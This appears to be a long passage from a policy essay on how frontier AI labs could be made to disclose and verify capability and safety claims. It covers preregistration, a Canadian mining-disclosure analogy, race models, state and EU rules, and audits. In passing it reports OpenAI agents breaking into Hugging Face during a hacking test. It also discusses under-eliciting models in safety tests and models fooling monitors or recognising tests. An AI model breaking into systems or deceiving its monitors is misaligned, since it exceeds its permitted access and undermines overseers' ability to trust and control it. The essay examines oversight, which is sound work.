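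Registration wouldn't have caught the sign error, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed. Proofs have to be checked separately. According to the Xena Project (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 for people to read. For a single famous conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a checked proof is enough to show that it is true. Registration is useful when a lab wants people to draw a conclusion about the model, such as how often it will succeed in the future.

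### What a lab would register

A useful entry would have to close off the main ways of improving a result after seeing it.

| Item | What the lab records | What readers could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, its scaffolding and its computing budget | The lab tested something stronger than the product |
| Task set | Every problem, or a sealed list of them | The lab dropped the problems that went badly |
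| Number of attempts | Tries per problem, and how the lab picks the final answer | One success followed 50 failures |
| Human help | Any hints, corrections or choices made by staff | An expert supplied the key idea |
| Measure of success | The score, who marks it, and what counts as partial success | The lab switched to a kinder measure |

A test result can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a problem in only 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. The lab could then truthfully say that the model solved the problem, even though a customer who pays for one attempt will probably not get a solution.

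Labs would object to publishing their plans, because rivals could learn from an entry that a strong mathematics model is nearly ready. They could instead register a cryptographic hash of the plan, as Anthropic did with software flaws it couldn't yet reveal, and publish the plan with the result. But a lab could then register hashes of 27 plans and publish only the plan with the best result. To prevent this, the registry would have to show how many hashes each lab had registered and require the lab to publish all the plans by a fixed date.

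A harder problem is that AI tests are quick. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, patients and official permission, so a company would struggle to run one in secret and then register a repeat. A lab can run most benchmarks in an afternoon. It could find out that its model scores 90%, register the test, run it again and announce the score as a preregistered result.

New tasks make it much harder for a lab to run a test secretly before registering it, because the lab can't rehearse on next year's olympiad problems or on questions that an outside organisation keeps private. For older benchmarks, someone would need to inspect the lab's logs to check for an earlier, unregistered run. Registration makes cheating riskier and easier to prove, but it doesn't replace verification.

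### Testing that never stops

The main practical objection to registration is that labs test their models all the time. Engineers may evaluate a model every few hours during training and compare hundreds of small changes. Registering every run would create a huge number of entries that nobody would read, and it would slow down the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability early.

Supporters of registration can reply that a lab needs to register only the tests it uses for public claims, which would exempt nearly all internal testing. But a lab usually decides to announce a result after seeing it, when it is too late to register the test.

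Medical researchers deal with this by separating exploration from confirmation. They can look for patterns in any data, but they treat a surprising pattern as a hypothesis to test in a new, registered trial. A lab could likewise treat the engineer's score as exploratory. If it wanted to announce the score, it would register a fresh test, ideally on problems the model hadn't seen, and publish the result whether or not it matched the original score. This might take a few days for a benchmark. For a set of 4,000 research problems it could be expensive, so the lab might reasonably test a random sample of a few hundred.

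A lab could also register its standard tests once, before training finishes, and promise to publish every score for the finished model. Most launch pages already use a fairly stable list of benchmarks. A standing entry would let readers see when a lab had dropped a benchmark on which its model scored badly, which they can now discover only by comparing old launch pages.

Banning labs from announcing unregistered results would go too far, since some of the most interesting results are surprises. Labs could still announce them with a label saying that no registered test supports them. The invented timelines post would need this label. "We saw a result tonight" doesn't identify a test, so a reader couldn't look it up even in a perfect registry. Readers could still check whether the lab had any registered tests under way, which would probably lead to new rumours about those tests.

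### A condition for publishing safety claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the leading machine learning conference, rather than a law, set conditions for papers claiming that a powerful model is safe. The paper criticizes an "evidential inversion", in which researchers share everything needed to repeat minor experiments but withhold the evidence for the most important safety claims.

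The proposal covers claims that a model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. It excludes plain benchmark scores unless they are used to support such a conclusion. For example, it would cover the claim that "our tests show that the model can't meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon", but not OpenAI's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

Each paper would list its safety claims and state which version of the model the researchers tested, in what setting, and with which safeguards switched on. The evidence for each claim would fall into one of three tiers:

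- Public: the researchers release the test questions, code and scoring rules so that anyone can repeat the test.
- Controlled: release would be dangerous, so independent reviewers examine the material in confidence and publish a statement on whether it is adequate.
- Restricted: nobody outside can see the material. The claim may appear in the paper as background, but it can't support a conclusion that the model is safe to release.

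The last tier is the most useful for a disclosure duty because it lets a lab keep a secret but makes the lab weaken its claim to match the evidence others can examine. Applied to capability claims, it would let OpenAI repeat Sam Altman's boast about its coming models only if it presents the boast as opinion rather than as a finding.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with a five-question checklist in the first year. In the second, a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government AI institutes would confidentially review at most five papers. In the third, published papers would carry labels, and penalties would range from a request for revision to rejection. The panel's small size shows how few people can do this work without ties to the labs.

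Proponents argue that labs would still publish at NeurIPS if it required registration, because they want the respect that comes with peer review. Some researchers do want that respect, but the labs depend on NeurIPS much less than drug companies depended on medical journals. OpenAI and Anthropic announce their most important safety conclusions in system cards on their own websites, where customers and officials read them.

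The proposal also doesn't require registration. Researchers would list their claims when they submit the paper, after they know the results. A reviewer could check whether the reported test was sound but might never hear about four earlier tests that went the other way. A lab making a safety claim has an incentive to report the test in which the model did worst, because a low score on a dangerous task looks reassuring. The lab could get that score by making little effort to bring out what the model can do. A registry for safety tests would therefore need to record the planned effort as well as the measure of success.

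### Canada's rule for mining claims

Canada has a rule that applies when someone makes a public claim, whereas registration begins with a test and the NeurIPS proposal begins with a paper. Canada adopted the rule in response to one of the largest frauds in mining history.

In the 1990s, a small Calgary company called Bre-X announced that it had found gold at Busang, Indonesia. Its estimates grew to about 70 million ounces, and its market value to about C$6 billion. But someone had been adding gold to the crushed rock before it reached the laboratory. In 1997, a prospective partner drilled its own holes next to Bre-X's and found almost nothing. An independent firm then confirmed that the samples had been falsified, and the shares became worthless.

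Canada's securities regulators responded in 2001 with *National Instrument 43-101*, a rule on what mining companies may tell the public. Any scientific or technical statement about an important project must be based on the work of a "qualified person", an engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' relevant experience and membership of a professional body that can discipline them. When a company first announces a significant estimate of the minerals at such a project, even in a press release or on its website, it must publish a full technical report within 45 days explaining the drilling, sampling, laboratory checks and calculation. For a first estimate, the qualified person must usually be independent of the company.

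The rule fits the five parts of a disclosure duty, and it needs surprisingly few changes to fit a frontier lab.

| Part | Mining company | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First public estimate of the minerals at an important site | First public claim of a specific result from an unreleased model |
| Content | Drilling, sampling, checks and method of calculation | Model version, tasks, attempts, human help and measure of success |
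| Recipient | Everyone, through a public database | Everyone, with dangerous details going to a regulator |
| Deadline | 45 days | 45 days, or before the model goes on sale if that is sooner |
| Penalty | Regulators can order a correction or halt trading, and the qualified person can face discipline | A correction as prominent as the claim, then fines |

This part of the rule requires a report only from companies that have made a claim, so a lab could keep quiet about its research. It could also make its claim at once and gather the paperwork afterwards. For OpenAI's o3, a report due 45 days after the preview would have explained the disputed FrontierMath score more than two months before customers could buy the model. Such a report would sometimes come too late to help investors, since cybersecurity shares fell within hours of the Mythos leak.

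The qualified person is harder to copy in AI. Geology has licensing bodies, agreed categories of evidence and a long history of court cases about both. AI evaluation has none of these, so someone who signed a misleading report could lose their reputation but would have no licence to lose. Unlike a gold deposit, a model can also change between the claim and the report. Canada wrote its rule because of the Bre-X fraud, which was exposed when other people drilled at the site. Similarly, a signed report on an unreleased model would be much more convincing if the signer could run the model, which depends on what access outside auditors get.

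The rule covers only statements made by a company or on its behalf, so it would not apply to the timelines post. Even if the lab's official account shared the post, the lab would not have to publish a report, because "a result" is not an estimate of anything. That duty would begin only with a specific claim, such as the FrontierMath score in one version of the post.

Canada's mining rules do cover vaguer claims. A company that hasn't drilled enough for a proper estimate may still describe what it hopes to find, but only as a range. It must add, just as prominently, that the figure is conceptual and that further exploration may not confirm it. A lab that adopted the timelines post could have to add a similar sentence: "This refers to one internal result that we have not confirmed in a registered test." The sentence would reveal no secrets and take a minute to write. It would also make the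 post much less exciting, so a lab that only wanted to start a rumour would probably leave the post on the researcher's account.

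## Effects on rival labs and governments

A detailed public report on an unreleased model, like the one Canada requires for a new mineral estimate, would also reach rival labs and foreign governments. Some argue that this would make competition safer, because a lab that knows how advanced its rivals are has less reason to rush. Mathematical models of technology races support this argument only under certain conditions.

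### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

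A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Their choices depend on what they know:

- **No information.** Neither team knows even its own capability, so each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But the cut also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams choose complete safety.
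- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, and its best choice is a safety level of half that number. Weak teams take more risks because they rarely win, so they seldom suffer from their own lack of precautions.
- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team could then win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to letting its rival win. The leader therefore has to cut its own level to 0.2, where undercutting it is no longer worthwhile. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

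Public information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the gap between the teams. If their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3, the chance of disaster is 80% when both teams know this and 25% when each knows only its own capability. If they are 1.4 and 0.2, a leader who knows about the gap can choose complete safety without losing its lead, while one who doesn't know accepts a 30% chance of disaster.

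The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to average over all possible capabilities.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster risk, no information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the first and third rows, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams learn each other's capabilities. In the second row it becomes safer, because weak teams take large risks when capabilities are private, while a leader ahead by at least 0.5 can take every precaution when they are public.

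The "no information" column doesn't describe frontier labs well, because they test their models constantly. It also depends on the assumption that a team can make its AI safe without knowing how capable the AI is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a different model, in which a lab is safe only while its AI stays within the range of capabilities it knows how to handle. A lab has to evaluate its AI to know when to hold back, so not knowing the AI's capabilities would be dangerous. The paper also argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability.

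### When luck decides the winner

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two competing states, a lead only improves a state's chances. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 77% chance if *m* is 6, and near certainty if *m* is 50.

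When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, even if it knows its rival is close behind. Public information is then safer than private information, because it still reassures states that are far apart. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when decisiveness rises above about 6.

They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and developers know how effort turns into results. Much of frontier AI arguably fits this description. The leading labs' best models also have similar scores on Epoch AI's index. Both points suggest that precise public information about unreleased models could make the race more dangerous. However, the theoretical models assume a single prize, while a lab that falls a month behind can still sell its products and catch up with its next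 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests before either wins. Each side then invests less in safety, because its own precautions prevent only part of the danger. AI development is probably closer to this kind of race, since labs in second and third place also train and use powerful models.

A lab that learns it is far behind may not give up, either. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's previous move. A simple game can't show how a lab's managers would behave, but this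 result is a reason to doubt that news of a large lead would reduce risk-taking.

Information about a rival's plans may be more useful than information about its test scores. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. At intermediate levels of danger, it can be stable for both firms to race or for both to slow down, because each does best by copying the other. In that situation, a lab would presumably find it easier to slow down if it had good evidence that its rival was doing the same.

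### The missile gap

All these models assume the information is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a state may invest too much in capability and too little in safety if it overestimates its rival. Their example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles.

In October 1957, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, it had learned that the estimates were wrong. The Soviet Union had four of these missiles, and the United States had 40. Khrushchev later admitted he had been bluffing.

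Khrushchev's missile bluff probably hurt the Soviet Union, because it gave Americans who wanted more missiles a powerful argument. But it can't explain the whole buildup. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after it knew it was ahead. The bluff was also persuasive partly because the U.S. Air Force's own estimates seemed to confirm it.

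Khrushchev wanted his rivals to hear him, while a lab employee who hints at a breakthrough may be thinking only of investors or friends. But foreign officials can read the same post. The invented timelines post carries no penalty for being false, so a sceptical official would ignore it. An official who fears falling behind more than wasting money might still use it to argue for a larger budget, especially if secret reports supported it.

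### Hints and sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI could also try to stop its development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect those states to sabotage its projects, by means ranging from secret cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the threat could discourage states from racing for dominance.

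The standoff depends on what states know about each other. A false hint could provoke an attack on a harmless project that accurate information could have prevented. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a state's decision to attack a rival's weapons programme depends more on how soon it expects the rival to finish than on whether the programme exists. The timelines post is a hint about how soon a project will finish.

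Critics of the sabotage argument reply that AI development has no clear moment, like a missile launch, at which a rival must act, so a state might attack too early because of a rumour or wait too long. Sabotage might also fail, because a lab can keep copies of its model in several places and move its work to other data centres. And an attack on a data centre could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. These are good reasons to doubt that the standoff would be stable, but hints can still be dangerous, because a government can act on a bad theory. Even so, a government is unlikely to attack because of one post, and would probably want confirmation from its own spies first.

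### What governments and rivals have done

The strongest evidence that labs' claims change government policy comes from the United States. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, senior US officials urgently met the heads of large banks. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos and Fable models, citing national security. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported that more than 50 cybersecurity leaders had asked the government to lift the restrictions because they made it harder to stop attacks. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

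Anthropic's claims were only one cause of these decisions. Outside testers had confirmed some of Mythos's hacking abilities, and US agencies had tried the model themselves. KIRO 7 reported that Senator Mark Warner said Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive US government systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

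Some social media users then claimed that the NSA had confirmed a breach. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explained that Warner was describing an authorised test, which he mentioned to argue for faster testing of new models before release. The NSA had made no official statement, so a foreign government trying to judge American capabilities would have had only a senator's account of a general's remark.

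Rival labs do respond to each other, but the clearest example is a response to a model that people could use, rather than to a claim alone. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. The post shows that OpenAI wanted people to think it was speeding up, but not how much its plans changed or whether it spent less time on safety.

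It is much harder to tell whether American labs' claims have changed policy in China. Chinese officials have many other reasons to invest in AI, including US limits on chip exports and the success of China's own labs. A new programme announced after an American claim could be a response to any of these instead. Washington officials' worries about how China might use American discoveries aren't evidence of what China has done. The case that labs' hints have already accelerated Chinese AI therefore rests mostly on theory.

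### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The clearest case of a government acting on labs' discoveries began with private reports rather than public claims. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs hadn't broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The conversations had been going on since the summer.

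*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked the labs to pause this research and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both accounts rely on unnamed people. VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all the labs paused.

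On December 2, the NSA (2026) publicly urged owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported similar calls from British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies.

The US government sent conflicting messages. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices issued on the same day. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Rumours had also spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption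 methods. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) quotes experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

The labs gave their own account three days later, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

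The labs didn't name the affected algorithms in their statement. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so readers had to take several important claims on trust. The labs said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". Bitcoin relies on one kind of cryptography to prove who owns the coins, and the labs didn't say whether that kind was affected. According to The Rupture Brief, the price of bitcoin rose by about 3% and then fell back the same afternoon.

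There are good reasons to keep the methods secret, since anyone who had them could start attacking systems that would take years to replace. Naming an algorithm would also tell attackers where to look, and even announcing that weaknesses exist gives rival researchers a reason to search for them. The case for withholding the dates is weaker because, although they might help rivals estimate how fast the labs' models are improving, they would also show how long the labs and the government waited before warning the public.

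Anthropic had been more open when the risk was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a common encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could check the work without putting anyone in immediate danger.

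The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) distinguishes delaying publication from slowing research. Goldwasser accepts that labs should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, particularly when people need time to repair their systems. But people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. If American labs stopped looking for weaknesses, an attacker might find one before they did.

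Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the labs cited the article in their statement to defend their research. The argument is still persuasive. A pause would protect people only if nobody else was likely to find the same weaknesses, and two labs had already found weaknesses independently. The NSA's concern about theft is a better reason to restrict access to the results than to stop producing them.

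### Who should receive what

It is better to decide who needs each kind of information than to require that all or none of it be published. In this case, publishing all the evidence behind the claim would have been dangerous, while publishing none would have left companies with less reason to replace their encryption quickly.

| Information | First recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test conditions behind a score the lab has announced | The public | Rivals already know the score, and the conditions help everyone judge it |
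| A correction to an exaggerated claim | The public | Rivals that overestimate a lab may speed up |
| The abilities of a model the lab hasn't mentioned, or the expected date of a major advance | A regulator | Rivals that learn they are close behind may cut corners |
| A method of attacking systems still in use | A regulator and the people who can repair the systems | Publication could help attackers before the repairs are finished |
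| A safety technique, or a fault that other labs' models may share | Rival labs, then the public | Other labs can make their own models safer |

Sharing safety techniques may also reduce enmity between rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could do this, and in their model, less enmity lowers the risk of disaster at every level of information.

Giving information only to a regulator has drawbacks, however. VandeHei reports that the US government has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders can't tell whether those decisions were sensible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing already encourages secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder.

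The NSA has the experts to judge a weakness in encryption, but it also breaks codes, so it may sometimes benefit from keeping a weakness secret. A second agency without an intelligence mission should therefore receive the same reports. The labs took a first step by also telling the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, about their progress. Confidentiality should end on a fixed date unless officials can justify extending it.

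The lab would privately tell the regulator what result the timelines post referred to. If the experiment had failed or the post was a joke, the lab could say so publicly and stop rivals from overreacting. If the result was a weakness in encryption, even confirming that the post was serious could send attackers looking for the weakness. A lab with that kind of discovery should report it to the government before its staff hint at it in public.

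## What regulators could check

A confidential report is useful only if someone can tell whether it is accurate. Officials in the United States and Europe already receive regular information about frontier models, but almost all of it comes from the labs.

### What officials learn today

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists what a lab must disclose. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, which is closer to a product label than to a set of test results. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they explain the omissions and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require them to include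 results unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as a mathematics score.

Before a model is released, California's officials depend on large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers send these to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. Only staff with a specific need may read the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) records amendments that replaced public disclosure of these risk assessments with confidential summaries. A California Assembly analysis describes another draft, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, late enough for the small auditing industry to grow. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the final law has no such audits and no dedicated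 regulator. The Office must review reports of critical incidents, but the law doesn't require it to check whether risk summaries are accurate.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 didn't apply.

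New York's RAISE Act is mostly similar, but it gives labs 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and requires more detailed safety frameworks, according to Kodama and Chen. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends the emphasis on transparency in all three states, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

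The European Union asks for more checking. Its AI Act applies to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model deployed in the EU. Many labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the code of practice, which explains how to comply. Signatories report on a model's risks to the European AI Office before putting it on the market. Kodama and Chen note that independent evaluators should also test each new frontier model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. Where appropriate, evaluators should also see the model's written reasoning and internal activity, and get a version with few safeguards.

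These standards became enforceable in August 2026, and the AI Office can ask to run its own tests on a model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so how far the Act applies to unreleased models is open to dispute.

The US government relies on voluntary access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a June executive order encourages labs to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The administration has kept the detailed framework private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about this. In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group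 ARI (2026) urged President Trump to release the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well officials test the models they receive.

Outside auditors will soon examine AI labs also. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31. There is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies set January dates for standards on internal controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so they may hire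 auditors before settling the standards the auditors will use.

| Source of information | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Uses, restrictions and summaries of risk assessments | The public | None required |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | None required |
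| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Much as in California | The public and New York State | No required audit |
| EU code of practice | Release in the EU, or a serious incident | Risk assessments, tests and incident details | European AI Office | Independent evaluators for most new frontier models |
| US early access | A planned release | The model itself | Federal agencies and some infrastructure operators | Agencies can test it, under unpublished rules |
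| White House accord | A date in the calendar | The safety of the company's models | The company, at least | The auditor |

If a lab announced that an unreleased model had scored 90% on a well-known benchmark, none of the triggers in the table would apply. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers public claims, but it doesn't require a lab to file evidence for them.

California may soon require more testing. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended independent tests at every stage of training, development and deployment. Gavin Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Mandatory tests during training would cover unreleased models, but a public claim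 still wouldn't trigger them. The tests are only a proposal for now.

### Filling in the quarterly summaries

A regulator that already knew roughly what a lab's internal models could do would find a surprising claim easier to judge. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a lab should disclose about these models. Besides benchmark scores and shares of computing power, their paper of April 2026 covers three areas:

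- **Usage:** what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the lab monitors the models, and whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the lab forbids, and what it plans to do if a model behaves in a worrying way.

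The paper's definition of an internal model covers any model that does sensitive work inside the lab, such as writing training code, even if customers can use it too. A narrower definition would let a lab stop reporting on a model the day it went on sale, even if staff were still using it to build the next one.

Charnock and colleagues would let a lab tell regulators about a new model family first and the public after a short delay, to keep rivals from learning too much. They concede that no arrangement removes the risk of embarrassment if officials dislike what they read.

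Regular reports of this kind would give officials a baseline. Suppose a lab's internal models had scored between 40% and 45% on a benchmark for three quarters, and an executive then announced 90%. An official would know that something unusual had happened or that the lab had tested the model differently. But the lab would supply the baseline too. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which influenced SB 53, argued that "Transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco industry's record of misleading the public (quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, likewise concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

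### Rerunning a test on hidden tasks

The easiest way to check a claimed score is to give the model new tasks of the same kind. The examiner must be able to query the exact version the lab tested, with the same scaffolding and computing budget. The lab must not see the tasks beforehand.

The examiner also needs enough tasks. A model that really succeeds 90% of the time will score 80% or lower on a set of 20 tasks about 13% of the time by chance. On 100 tasks, this happens about 0.2% of the time. A score that low on 100 tasks is therefore strong evidence against the claim, unless the new tasks are harder than the original ones. The examiner can check this by running an older public model on both the original and new tasks. If it scores about the same on each set, the sets are probably equally difficult.

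A rerun can't show how the lab got its original result. The lab may have tried 27 versions and announced the best one, and a regulator could learn this only from the lab's records. An examiner who sees only answers also can't be sure that the lab has connected the right model, or that no person is helping the model. A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because better scaffolding or more attempts might have brought it out. This is another reason why it is harder to verify that a model lacks an ability than that it has one.

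### Access for government institutes

Government institutes can test abilities that are too dangerous for a public benchmark. They may know about secret attacks or weapons research, and their staff can test models with the safeguards switched off. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute supplied the best independent evidence on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, using tests it designed itself.

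For this work, an institute needs more access than a chat window gives. The model's written reasoning can show whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and measurements of its internal activity may reveal something the reasoning leaves out. The institute also needs time, because in three days it will mostly repeat the lab's own tests, while in the EU's 20 business days it can build new ones.

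Even a good institute can observe a model only under the test conditions the institute sets up, such as the undefended networks in the Mythos tests. In the United States and Britain, access also depends largely on the lab's cooperation, so an institute that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing access. If it publishes nothing, its findings may inform officials but won't reach customers and investors.

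### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Some claims, such as Anthropic's productivity figure for Mythos Preview, are about an organisation as well as a model. Testing the model on hidden tasks could not confirm that figure, but an auditor could examine records of completed work and interview staff who had no reason to overstate the model's usefulness.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits based on this deeper access. Auditors could examine a model's internals, how the lab trained it, how the lab divides its computing power, and what the lab's managers decided. They would publish a summary and give the full report to the lab's board and sometimes a regulator. Because AI systems change quickly, auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed.

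The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

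An audit report that said only "verified" would hide these differences. If a lab gave level 1 auditors a selected folder of test results, they might confirm that the folder supported the claim without learning that other results existed. The proposal concerns safety and security claims, such as a statement that a model can't escape its developer's control. It wouldn't normally cover a claimed mathematics record, so lawmakers who wanted audits of capability claims would have to ask for them.

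The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to report favourably. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance services, raised the question of who audits the auditors soon after the White House accord (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that supervises the accountants of US listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a lab. Several of these writers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they too might gain from a larger market for audits.

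### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

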